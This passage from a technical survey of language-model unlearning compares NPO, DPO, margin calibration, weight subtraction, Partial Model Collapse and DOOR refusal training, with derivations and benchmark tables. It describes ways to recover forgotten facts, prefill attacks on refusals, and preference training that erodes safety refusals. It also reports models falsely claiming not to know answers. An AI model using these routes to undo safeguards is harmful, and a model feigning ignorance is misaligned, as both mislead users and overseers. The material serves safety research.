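According to the analysis, memorized details should also be easier to remove than general patterns, because a detail peculiar to one example shares little curvature with other examples. To test this, Chang and Khanna added noise to CIFAR-10 images so that a classifier had to memorize more of them, then applied combined ascent and descent. After 450 steps, the average forget loss was 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most. They report only the forget loss in this test, so the faster rise with more noise could partly reflect wider damage to the model.

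They did not test language models, and they acknowledge that memorizing text word for word may involve other mechanisms. Still, the prediction fits the evidence from Jang and colleagues, who removed small sets of memorized passages with little damage. Harmful and harmless answers share a habit of following instructions helpfully, so removing that habit from harmful answers alone should be much harder.

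### False and unstable "I don't know" answers

If a model has lost some of its knowledge, users need it to admit the gap instead of inventing an answer. Gu and colleagues define honest unlearning as unlearning after which the model remains able and honest on retained topics and consistently acknowledges what it no longer knows. They tested nine methods on hazardous biology, mainly with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model.

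Besides the multiple-choice tests, they asked the model about 1,200 open questions and counted how often it refused or expressed uncertainty. After each refusal, they asked whether it was sure it did not know, and counted "yes" or another refusal as consistent. They multiplied the refusal rate by the consistency rate to find the share of questions refused in both rounds. A model that agrees with almost anything would do well on the follow-up, so consistency alone is weak evidence of honesty.

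Models trained with ascent-based methods rarely refused to answer, even when the prompt told them to refuse if unsure. In a replication on a second model, the refusal rate fell from 5.9 per cent before unlearning to between 0 and 0.2 per cent after gradient difference, NPO or SimNPO (a simplified NPO). When Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, a model trained with NPO produced abnormal repeated tokens. Another, trained with RMU, which scrambles the internal activations for forget-set text, invented a description of the drug.

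"Dishonest" is a poor description of such output, since a broken model is not hiding anything. The word fits better when a model replies "I don't know" to a question it can still answer. Gu and colleagues found this after training on "I don't know" replies. In the replication, the trained model refused 15 per cent of the open questions but still answered 70.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 71.1 per cent before training. It maintained its refusal in only about a third of the follow-ups. A reply such as "I can't help with that" would avoid the false claim, although training on refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests.

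ReVa, the proposed remedy, starts from a model already treated with RMU. It records the model's internal activations just before the model replies to each of 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular stranger has. It then trains the weights so that forget-set text produces activations close to the average of those recordings. A retain term protects the model's handling of other text, and the method adds no computation when the model runs.

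| Training on Zephyr | Refused once | Refused in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa left general knowledge almost unchanged and took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for "I don't know" training. However, the refusal rate still fell under repeated questioning, from 64 per cent in the first round of a longer test to 25 per cent in the fifth. ReVa also had almost no effect on a model that had not first gone through RMU. Gu and colleagues did not apply it to models damaged by gradient ascent, so it has not been shown to repair them.

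### What ordinary benchmarks miss

Gu and colleagues measured utility in three ways, and the results often disagree. One is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The other two are how often the model followed instructions and how many factual questions it answered correctly in its own words. The paper calls the second model both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, so it could be either.

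| Model and training | MMLU | Instructions followed | Correct factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, none | 58.5 | 99% | 1,591 |
| Zephyr, gradient difference | 42.6 | 0% | 53 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 43.7 | 0% | 53 |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 49.5 | 95% | 1,332 |
| Second model, none | 63.8 | 100% | 1,720 |
| Second model, gradient difference | 46.2 | 90% | 505 |
| Second model, NPO | 50.6 | 76% | 519 |
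| Second model, SimNPO | 55.8 | 1% | 39 |

Zephyr is the clearest case of damage short of collapse. After SimNPO, it followed instructions almost as well as before, but its MMLU score fell by nine points and it answered a sixth fewer factual questions correctly.

On the second model, SimNPO had the best MMLU score of the three methods but by far the fewest correct factual answers. Its accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions was 28 per cent, close to guessing. A developer who checked only those two multiple-choice scores would conclude that SimNPO had removed the dangerous knowledge with only a modest loss of general ability, even though the model could hardly answer a question. The scores probably did not reflect this damage because multiple-choice tests usually compare the probabilities of the listed options, so the model does not have to write anything.

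Averages can also hide damage to particular examples. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues therefore report the 95th percentile of the gap between unlearned and retrained models, which measures the harm to the worst-affected examples. The experiments in *How Hard Can It Be?* suggest that testing on retained examples about topics far from the forget set will understate the harm to topics close to it, such as ordinary advice about locks.

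Small changes in formatting can change the result completely. Gu and colleagues put the same multiple-choice questions in seven formats, which differed in details such as line breaks and option labels. After SimNPO, the second model chose "I don't know" 57 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 49 points. The model would produce almost exactly these figures if it always chose that option in four formats and never in the other three, so a test in only one format would have given a rate near 100 per cent or near zero.

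## Replacing raw gradient ascent with safer losses

Bounded adapters limit how far gradient ascent can move the weights, but they leave the ascent loss unchanged. *Negative Preference Optimization*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, introduced the NPO loss, which pushes less against an unwanted response as that response becomes less likely. Many variants have followed. Other methods drop ascent altogether. One trains a copy of the model to memorise the unwanted responses and then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction, and another trains the model on selected samples of its own answers.

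### The NPO loss

NPO starts from DPO, which trains on a better and a worse response to the same prompt. For any response, let *r* be its probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference model. If *r*<sub>w</sub> belongs to the better response and *r*<sub>l</sub> to the worse one, the DPO loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\log r_w - \beta\log r_l\big)$$

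where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>) and β is a positive number that the developer sets. A forget set supplies the worse response but no better one, so Zhang and colleagues leave out the first term and double the loss:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)$$

This loss approaches zero as the unwanted response becomes less likely, and, unlike the negated cross-entropy in raw ascent, it cannot fall any further.

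The reference model is frozen, so ∇*r* = *r*∇log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta-1}\,\nabla r}{1+r^{\beta}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the forget loss with its sign reversed. A step of descent on the NPO loss is therefore a step of ascent on the forget set, multiplied by

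$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

The table gives this multiplier for two values of β.

| *r* | *w* with β = 1 | *w* with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |
| 10<sup>−20</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup> | 0.02 |

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are the same, so *r* is 1 and NPO takes exactly the same step as gradient ascent. The two methods differ only once the response has become less likely. With β at 1, the push almost disappears when the response is a hundred times less likely than at the start, while with β at 0.1 it still has about three-quarters of its original strength. As β approaches zero, *w* approaches 1 for every *r*, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO then turns into gradient ascent, so a developer who chooses a very small β gets little of NPO's protection.

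The effect of β also depends on response length, because *r* is computed over the whole response. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the probability of every token by 5 per cent. For a 10-token answer, *w* is still 0.97. For a 200-token lock-picking guide, *r* falls to about 0.00004 and *w* to 0.53.

Yin and colleagues also point out that once one token has become very unlikely, the push on every other token in the response weakens. This reduces a danger of raw ascent, which keeps training on the rest of a guide long after the model has stopped writing the guide's opening.

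NPO does not specify what the model should do instead. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives this as a difference from DPO, which needs a preferred response. NPO saves the work of writing one, but in the four-token example it has the same weakness as ascent, because its first step moves most of A's lost probability to B, the other break-in guide.

### Why NPO diverges more slowly

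Zhang and colleagues prove their main theorem for a two-class logistic classifier, trained on a forget set whose examples have little in common and without any retain data. Under gradient ascent, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number. NPO therefore needs exponentially more steps to move the weights equally far, so Zhang and colleagues describe its approach to collapse as exponentially slower.

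Suppose each step of gradient ascent adds 1 to the loss on a single response, so each step of NPO adds *w*. The table compares the approximate total increase under the two methods.

| Steps | Ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 | 9.9 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, ascent adds 9,000 to the loss, while NPO with β at 1 adds only 2.3. But the loss still rises in all three columns and would keep rising as long as training continued. Zhang and colleagues consider some divergence necessary and "perhaps unavoidable", since the aim is to undo earlier training. Their theorem doesn't show how many steps are safe for a language model, where the damage also depends on how much the forget set overlaps with other data.

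### The experiment on invented authors

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the fictitious authors in *TOFU*, using ten passes through the forget set. They compared NPO with gradient ascent, "I do not know" training, DPO and a related preference method, most of them with and without a retain term. They counted forgetting as meaningful if forget quality, the same p-value that Garg and colleagues reported, exceeded 0.05.

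Several methods passed when forgetting 1 per cent of the authors, but only versions of NPO passed at 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, NPO with cross-entropy on the retain set was the only method that both passed and kept most of the model's utility. The comparison plots each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest, which favours unstable methods because a developer would not know in advance when to stop. In the 1 per cent task, the forget quality of ascent peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply, while that of NPO levelled off.

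The retain term contributed a lot to this success. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, both forget quality and utility improved. They suggest that the retain set preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes the kind of wrong answer a retrained model would. In the 10 per cent task, raising the weight to 5 reduced forget quality again. Larger forget sets needed a higher weight. With a weight of 5 for forgetting half of the authors and 12 for forgetting 90 per cent, forget quality exceeded 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55.

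The trained model's sample answers were all fluent, and only those about forgotten authors were wrong. This is close to ideal for deleting data, because a model that never saw an author would also guess. It is less useful for harmful requests, because a model that answers the question about the neighbour's door with a different fluent guide has not refused. A developer who wants a refusal has to train on one too.

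### NPO can still collapse

In later experiments, NPO also collapsed when training continued for too long. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin et al., 2025) tested ascent and NPO on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles or books, and found that NPO collapsed later than ascent. NPO barely changed the model's predictions on the forget set at first. It then unlearned for a short time before the model quickly deteriorated, so a developer would have had to stop the run at almost exactly the right moment.

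Training strength mattered just as much on GPT-Neo 125M, which Dong and colleagues trained to forget memorized passages. At the lower strength, NPO cut a measure of how much text an attacker could extract from 0.202 to 0.114, while MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell only from 0.718 to 0.685. Doubling the strength cut extraction to 0.038, but MAUVE fell to 0.026 and average accuracy on six benchmarks dropped from 50 to 42 per cent. Dong and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned NPO less carefully than its inventors did, but a loss that fails when its strength doubles still leaves little room for error in choosing that strength.

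NPO can also do damage that the usual tests miss. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) looked for words from *TOFU*'s forget set in unrelated Wikipedia text. After NPO, the probability of those words was on average 0.12 lower than under a model trained only on the retain set, and some fell from almost 1 to almost 0. An unlearned model should forget, for example, that a particular author was a carpenter, but still be able to write "carpenter" in an article about furniture.

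They also turned 84 of the forgotten questions into multiple-choice form. When one option had a very low probability after NPO, it was often the correct answer. Someone who knew about the unlearning could therefore recover forgotten facts by choosing the least likely option. A weaker push does not remove this problem, because NPO still specifically lowers the probability of the correct answer, and nothing makes it stop when that answer becomes as likely as any other guess.

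### Where the retain term stops the push

Yin and colleagues asked where unlearning methods come to rest when they combine a forget term with a retain term. They measured the margin of each token in an unwanted answer:

$$m_\theta(t) = \log\frac{p_{\text{unwanted}}}{p_{\text{rival}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>unwanted</sub> is the probability of the unwanted token at position *t*, and *p*<sub>rival</sub> is that of the likeliest other token. The margin is positive when the unwanted token is the model's first choice and negative when another token is more likely. (Garg and colleagues used "margin" for roughly the opposite quantity, the lead of the strongest rival.) In the four-token example, A starts at 0.60 and B at 0.30, so A's margin is log 2, or 0.69. One combined step of ascent on A and descent on the refusal lowers it to −0.31. The token that is now more likely than A is the other break-in guide,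 so the negative margin does not mean the model has become safe.

Yin and colleagues compared 14 unlearning methods on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each trained to forget 10 per cent of *TOFU*'s authors. In each answer, they measured the margin at the token where the model was least certain, because a model can easily predict many words in an answer even if it was never trained on the author. They used a model trained only on the retain set as the reference.

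| Model | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the retain set | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 |
| After NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 |
| After gradient difference | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 |

A margin of −4.01 means the strongest rival is about 55 times as likely as the forgotten token. After NPO on the smallest model, the strongest rival was only about eight times as likely. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the margin ended above that of the model trained only on the retain set. Yin and colleagues call this the margin cliff. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, which had lost its general abilities.

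The balance between the two terms causes this. The forget and retain sets share many words and phrases. In this test, 44 per cent of the word pairs in the forget set also appeared in the retain set. Making a forgotten answer less likely therefore raises the retain loss, and the retain term's gradient opposes the change. NPO's gradient weakens as the answer becomes less likely, so the two gradients eventually cancel, and more training does not help much after that.

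Gradient difference has no such weakening, so only training on the retain set can limit the ascent, and on the largest model that was not enough. Ascent can go unchecked if the retain term is somewhat weaker or the forget set has less in common with the retain set.

Yin and colleagues support the explanation with a theorem, but it proves less than the word "theorem" suggests. It assumes that the retain term keeps the odds of the forgotten tokens above some floor, and deduces that the margin must also stay above a floor. The deduction takes one line, since no rival can have a probability above 1 − *p* if the forgotten token has probability *p*. There is a reason to expect the assumption to hold for NPO, but Yin and colleagues say they have no derivation for gradient difference and assume it there. Measuring the odds directly was enough to confirm the conclusion in 34 of the 42 cases.

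### Margin calibration

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to keep pushing after NPO's own push has faded, but only until the margin reaches a target. Margin calibration is a short extra run on a model that has already gone through unlearning. The original method's loss stays in place, and the new run adds a penalty on each token of the forgotten answers:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\Big(1 + e^{\kappa\,(m_\theta(t) - m_{\text{target}}(t))}\Big)$$

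The target is the margin that a model trained only on the retain set gives to the same token. With κ = 5, as in the experiments, the penalty pushes the margin down with 99 per cent of its full strength when the margin is 1 above the target, 50 per cent when it is at the target, and 0.7 per cent when it is 1 below. The penalty's push fades only after the margin has passed the target, whereas NPO's fades as the response becomes unlikely, even if the margin is still too high. A KL penalty on a separate set of ordinary instructions limits the damage elsewhere.

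Calibration brought 66 of 70 models below the comparison model's margin. It also made forgotten answers harder to recover. After an attacker fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter models on 20 forgotten examples, their answers to other forgotten questions had an average overlap of 0.18 with the correct answers, compared with 0.41 without calibration.

On the smallest model, average utility across the 14 methods fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when Yin and colleagues scored both versions the same way. General knowledge held up better on the larger models, where MMLU scores stayed within three percentage points for 11 of the 14 methods. This suggests that much of the harm is to knowledge close to the forget set, such as facts about authors that the model should remember.

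The method also overshoots because its penalty has no term that raises a margin that has fallen too low. On the smallest model, the average margin ended 30.8 below the target. One test for whether a text was in the training data scored 0.85 before calibration and 0.17 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance, so an attacker could reverse the test's results and be right most of the time.

A developer usually has no model trained only on the retain set, since the point of unlearning is to avoid training one. A second version of the method takes its target from the original model. It was almost as resistant to relearning, but its average utility fell further, to 0.07. Neither version specifies what the model should respond with instead.

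### Memorising in order to forget

NPO and margin calibration both still lower the probability of unwanted responses directly. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* by Huang, Wang and colleagues rejects this approach and proposes a three-step method to reach the same result using only gradient descent.

1. Copy the original model and keep the original frozen as the reference model.
2. Train the copy by gradient descent to give the unwanted responses more reliably, with a KL penalty that keeps its predictions on the retain set close to the reference model's.
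3. Subtract the resulting change from the original weights, multiplied by a strength α.

If θ<sub>ref</sub> stands for the original weights and θ<sub>mem</sub> for those of the copy, the final weights are

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{mem}} - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose memorisation raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53. With α at 4, that weight in the final model is 0.50 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.38. Liu, Dou and colleagues had earlier used a similar subtraction on harmful answers. This method adds a KL penalty during memorisation and uses larger subtraction strengths.

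The method is closer to gradient ascent than the title suggests. After one small step of descent with learning rate η, the copy's weights are θ<sub>ref</sub> − η∇*L*<sub>forget</sub>, because the KL penalty has zero gradient when the two models are identical. Subtracting α times this change from θ<sub>ref</sub> gives θ<sub>ref</sub> + αη∇*L*<sub>forget</sub>, which is exactly a step of gradient ascent. Over a whole run, Huang and colleagues found that memorisation moved the weights in almost the opposite direction to NPO, so subtracting that change moved them in a similar direction to NPO.

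Descent on the unwanted responses moves the weights more slowly as the copy memorises them, whereas ascent moves them faster as the model loses them. The developer also chooses the strength after training and can try several without retraining. Computing the weights for five strengths took 4.7 seconds.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B on the news articles in MUSE. The table shows how well each model answered questions about the articles it should forget and those it should remember.

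| Model | Articles to forget | Articles to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the forget set | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Memorisation, α = 1 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| Memorisation, α = 4 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| Memorisation, α = 8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

The scores for retained articles are impressive, especially compared with those for NPO, which Huang and colleagues ran without a retain term. A strength of 1 is best for deleting data because it produces the model closest to one trained without the forget set, whereas a strength of 4 removes far too much. A strength of 4 would be better for removing a harmful behaviour.

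On *TOFU* the advantage was smaller. Forget quality rose from 0.015 at a strength of 0.5 to 0.063 at 4, just above the threshold that Zhang and colleagues use, then fell to 0.032 at 8. Gradient ascent scored 0.014 in the same test and the model kept its utility, so those runs were too mild to show whether the new method is more stable.

The paper's proof that training cannot collapse applies to the copy, which the developer throws away, and not to the final model, whose weights lie on the other side of the original and were not produced by any training step. Extrapolation works if the model's output changes roughly linearly as the weights move. That approximation gets worse as α grows, which is consistent with the lower score at a strength of 8. The final model also relearned hazardous knowledge after further training. Its score on a test of that knowledge rose from 0.54 to 3.82, compared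 with 5.21 for the original, and the rise was nearly as large as after gradient ascent.

Dong and colleagues warn that any method that trains an extra model to memorise the forget set creates a serious risk if that model leaks. For harmful behaviour, the extra model would be a copy further trained to write text such as guides to breaking into houses.

The basic method does not specify what the model should say instead. A variant does, but it brings back gradient ascent. It trains the copy to avoid the preferred response, so that subtracting the change makes that response more likely. This training raises a loss that has no upper limit, so the argument that descent prevents collapse no longer applies even to the copy. The variant remained stable in the published tests, scoring 1.5 on the articles to forget and 53.6 on those to remember.

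### Training on the model's own answers

Another way to avoid ascent is to train toward a target that the model can reach. Dong and colleagues' method, UNDIAL, lowers the unwanted token's logit by a fixed amount in the original model's output and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities, so the loss stops changing the model once they match. The original model's probabilities for the other tokens determine what replaces the unwanted one, which in the four-token example would favour the other break-in guide.

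Scholten and colleagues let the target change as the model changes. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, deliberately causes the collapse that comes from training on synthetic data, but only on the forget set's prompts. It repeats the following steps.

1. Sample several responses to each of these prompts from the current model.
2. Give each response a score. In the experiments, the score was one minus its word overlap with the answer that the original model gave.
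3. Pick one response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked.
4. Train the model on that response by gradient descent, along with ordinary examples from the retain set.

A simple case shows why this works. Suppose the model gives the lock-picking guide 90 per cent of the time and refuses 10 per cent of the time. The method draws five samples and always picks a refusal if there is one. The chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 per cent, so if training makes the model match what the method picks, its refusal rate rises to 41 per cent. The next round brings this to 93 per cent and the one after that to almost 100. However, if the model never refuses to begin with, there are no refusals to pick and the rate stays at zero.

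Scholten and colleagues prove the general result that the average score approaches its maximum if the original model sometimes gives a response with that score. The proof assumes perfect training and unlimited samples. It also concerns only the score, so the outcome depends on which responses score highly.

The experiments tested Partial Model Collapse on three models with up to 12 billion parameters, which had to forget 10 per cent of the fictitious authors in *TOFU*. Each method was tried with 100 combinations of settings, and Partial Model Collapse achieved the best trade-off between forgetting and utility on all three models. It also did less damage to unrelated text than NPO, and it did not make the correct answer stand out as the least likely option. When forced to begin its response with "The answer is:", a model trained to say "I don't know" often revealed the fact it was supposed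 to forget, while a model trained with Partial Model Collapse revealed much less.

The method can specify what the model should do instead, but the published score rewards any response that differs from the original answer. The trained models produced invented facts, gibberish, or phrases such as "The answer is not available". A differently worded break-in guide could score about as well as a refusal, so a developer who wants to remove harmful behaviour would need a score that measures harm.

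The method never trains directly on the information it should remove, which Scholten and colleagues present as an advantage. This advantage is only partial because the first samples often contain that information, and the score compares every sample with the original model's answer, which also contains it. Sampling also adds computation to each pass. During training, utility dropped sharply when the output collapsed, and later recovered, so stopping a run at the wrong time would leave a damaged model. Scholten and colleagues did not test whether relearning would restore the forgotten answers.

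Partial Model Collapse reduced utility much more in an outside test. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (*LLM Ghostbusters*, 2026) wanted to stop coding models from recommending software packages that do not exist, because an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method cut the share of invented packages from 21 to 12 per cent, but the average score on coding tests fell from 67 to 52. On a 16-billion-parameter model, the coding score fell from 77 to 68. Scholten and colleagues had found almost no effect on general benchmarks, but those were multiple-choice tests, and writing a working program is more demanding.

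In the same study, raw ascent on the invented names cut their share to 7 per cent on the smaller model and left the coding score unchanged, while NPO cut it only to 14 per cent. Ascent acted on only a few tokens in each response, which probably explains why it did so little harm. A slower loss such as NPO is safer when training covers whole responses, but it can also leave more of the unwanted behaviour in place.

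Spracklen and colleagues obtained their best result by applying NPO to the invented package names and gradient descent to the real ones in the model's answers. They also applied descent to the remaining text, after finding that leaving it out of training badly damaged the model's coding ability. With NPO but no descent on real names, 12.4 per cent of the recommended packages were still invented, and with descent on real names but no NPO, the figure was 12.1 per cent. With both, it was 2.6 per cent, and the average coding score rose slightly, from 67.0 to 68.6. The larger model's share of invented packages fell from 28 to 6 per cent, but its coding score also fell, from 77 to 73.

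## Pairing unlearning with refusal training

Unlike NPO, DPO trains on a preferred response as well as a rejected one, so a single loss combines gradient descent on the preferred response with gradient ascent on the rejected one. Using one loss for both keeps training stable, but it can also stop training before the model has learned to refuse, so some later methods separate the two again.

### One factor for both halves

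With *r*<sub>w</sub> and *r*<sub>l</sub> as in the earlier DPO formula, write the gap between the preferred and rejected responses as

$$g = \log r_w - \log r_l$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then −(1/β) log σ(β*g*). The slope of −log σ(*t*) is −σ(−*t*), and the reference model is frozen, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -s\,\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad s = \sigma(-\beta g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta g}}$$

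*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, leaves out the 1/β. This makes the gradient β times as large, which has much the same effect as changing the learning rate.

The expression in brackets combines descent on the preferred response with ascent on the rejected one, at equal weight. The factor *s* multiplies both, starting at one half because the model and the reference model are initially identical, and falling towards zero as the gap widens. In the four-token example, with the refusal preferred and the lock-picking guide rejected, the first DPO step is half the size of the equal-weight step. The probability of the refusal rises from 0.05 to 0.10, that of the guide falls from 0.60 to 0.46, and that of the other break-in guide rises from 0.30 to 0.38.

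The two methods diverge later in the run. At step size 1, the equal-weight pair keeps widening the gap by 2 per step, while DPO with β at 0.1 widens it by only about 29 in the first 100 steps and 53 in the first 1,000. This is the same slow growth as the loss under NPO.

However, *s* depends only on the gap. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model at first refuses the question about the neighbour's house once in a million attempts. Training then makes the refusal ten times as likely and a 200-token lock-picking guide *e*<sup>50</sup> times less likely. The guide becomes that unlikely if the probability of each of its tokens falls by only 22 per cent. The gap is now about 52, and *s* is 0.005, a hundredth of its starting value. The push towards refusing has almost disappeared, even though the model still refuses only once in 100,000 attempts.

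Rafailov and colleagues included the factor because training can collapse without it. They tested an "unlikelihood" baseline that raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without the factor. They used it in a simple experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, but left it out of their summarization and dialogue experiments because its output there was mostly meaningless. One summary of a post about a relationship consisted almost entirely of the word "when". They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probability. The baseline is the combined objective with no retain term, so its failure is direct evidence that training on good responses to the same prompts does not by itself prevent collapse.

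### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The gap between the preferred and rejected responses can also widen while both lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and finds it even when training on one prompt with one-word responses. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of that lost probability went to "Yes".

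The four-token example cannot produce this result because its logits are separate, so a DPO step always raises the preferred token's probability. In a real model, each token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state **h** and that token's output vector, and a DPO step moves **h** along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. Suppose the preferred token "No" has the vector (−1, 1), the rejected token "Never" has (−2, 1), and "Yes" has (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0). Moving **h** one unit in that direction changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, of "No" by −1, and of "Never" by −2. The step raises "No" relative to "Never", as DPO requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

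For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. If **H**<sub>w</sub> and **H**<sub>l</sub> are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses, then

$$\text{CHES} = \mathbf{H}_w \cdot \mathbf{H}_l - \|\mathbf{H}_w\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. In tests on three models, training on pairs with higher scores reduced the preferred responses' probability more.

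The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, marked refusals as preferred over other responses, and trained the models with DPO. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 2B.

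Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding ordinary gradient descent on the preferred responses also prevented it, although refusal rates rose less than with filtering. Training on a separate dataset of human-labelled responses caused no displacement. A forget set that pairs harmful guides with refusals should be fairly safe from displacement, because the two responses are so different. The danger is greater for a developer who takes a model that already refuses most harmful requests and trains it on samples of its own output.

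### Separating the halves

Zhao et al. (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, remove the shared factor and give each half its own loss. Let *y*<sub>s</sub> be a refusal, *y*<sub>h</sub> a harmful answer to the same prompt *x*, and *y*<sub>h,<k</sub> the opening of that answer, up to a cut-off point *k* that varies between examples. Their method, DOOR, combines three terms:

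$$L = -\log p_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}) + \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r_h^{\beta}) + c\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term is descent steering, including on cases where the model has already begun a harmful answer. The second is the loss from *Negative Preference Optimization*, where *r*<sub>h</sub> is the harmful answer's probability relative to the reference model. The third preserves ordinary abilities. The gradient printed in the paper has inconsistent constants, but differentiating the loss directly gives

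$$\nabla L = -\nabla\log p_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}) + \frac{2r_h^{\beta}}{1+r_h^{\beta}}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_h \mid x) + c\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}$$

The multiplier on the harmful answer now depends only on that answer, and the multiplier on the refusal is always 1. The refusal's gradient still shrinks as the model's probability of refusing approaches 1, so this half of the loss stops changing the model once it has learned the refusal. The table compares the multipliers at β = 0.1.

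| State of training | DPO, both halves | DOOR, refusal | DOOR, harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal 10 times as likely, harmful answer *e*<sup>50</sup> times less likely | 0.005 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Refusal a million times as likely, harmful answer unchanged | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is the earlier case, where the model has nearly stopped writing the guide but still hardly ever refuses. DOOR keeps raising the probability of the refusal at full strength there. In the third row, the model has learned the refusal first, and DPO now lowers the probability of the harmful answer less strongly too.

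Training on partly written answers matters at least as much as the multipliers. Ordinary DPO doesn't train the model to refuse once it has started writing the lock-picking guide. DOOR does, and it also extends the cancellation described earlier to later tokens of the guide. If the refusal follows the first 20 tokens of the guide, the refusal's first token competes directly with the guide's 21st. Varying the cut-off spreads this competition over many positions.

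### Giving some refusal tokens more weight

Some words in a refusal matter more than others. If a model has begun to write a harmful answer, the difficult step is the change of course, and once the model has written "I can't", the rest of the sentence is easy to predict. Zhao et al. therefore tested a second version, W-DOOR, which replaces the refusal term with a weighted sum over its tokens:

$$-\sum_t \omega_t \log p_\theta(y_{s,t} \mid x, y_{h,<k}, y_{s,<t})$$

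The weight ω<sub>t</sub> rises with the token's estimated reward, which is based on the ratio of its probability under a model already trained with DPO to its probability under the reference model. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.2 under the DPO model and 0.001 under the reference model, while a later word has a probability of 0.95 under both. The first word's ratio is 200, so it gets a large weight, whereas the later word's ratio is 1. The unlearning and retain terms stay the same. The method needs a DPO-trained model to supply the weights, which adds computation.

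### What unlearning adds

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The table shows Llama's results on attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

| Training | Attack success | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.577 |
| Refusal training alone | 0.071 | 0.564 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.564 |
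| DOOR | 0.055 | 0.565 |
| W-DOOR | 0.034 | 0.573 |

DOOR cut the success rate by 49 percentage points. Refusal training alone accounts for nearly 48 of them, and adding NPO removed only another 1.6, as expected from the arithmetic of a single step. Refusal training alone also did much better than DPO, which fits the argument that DPO's shared factor shrinks too early.

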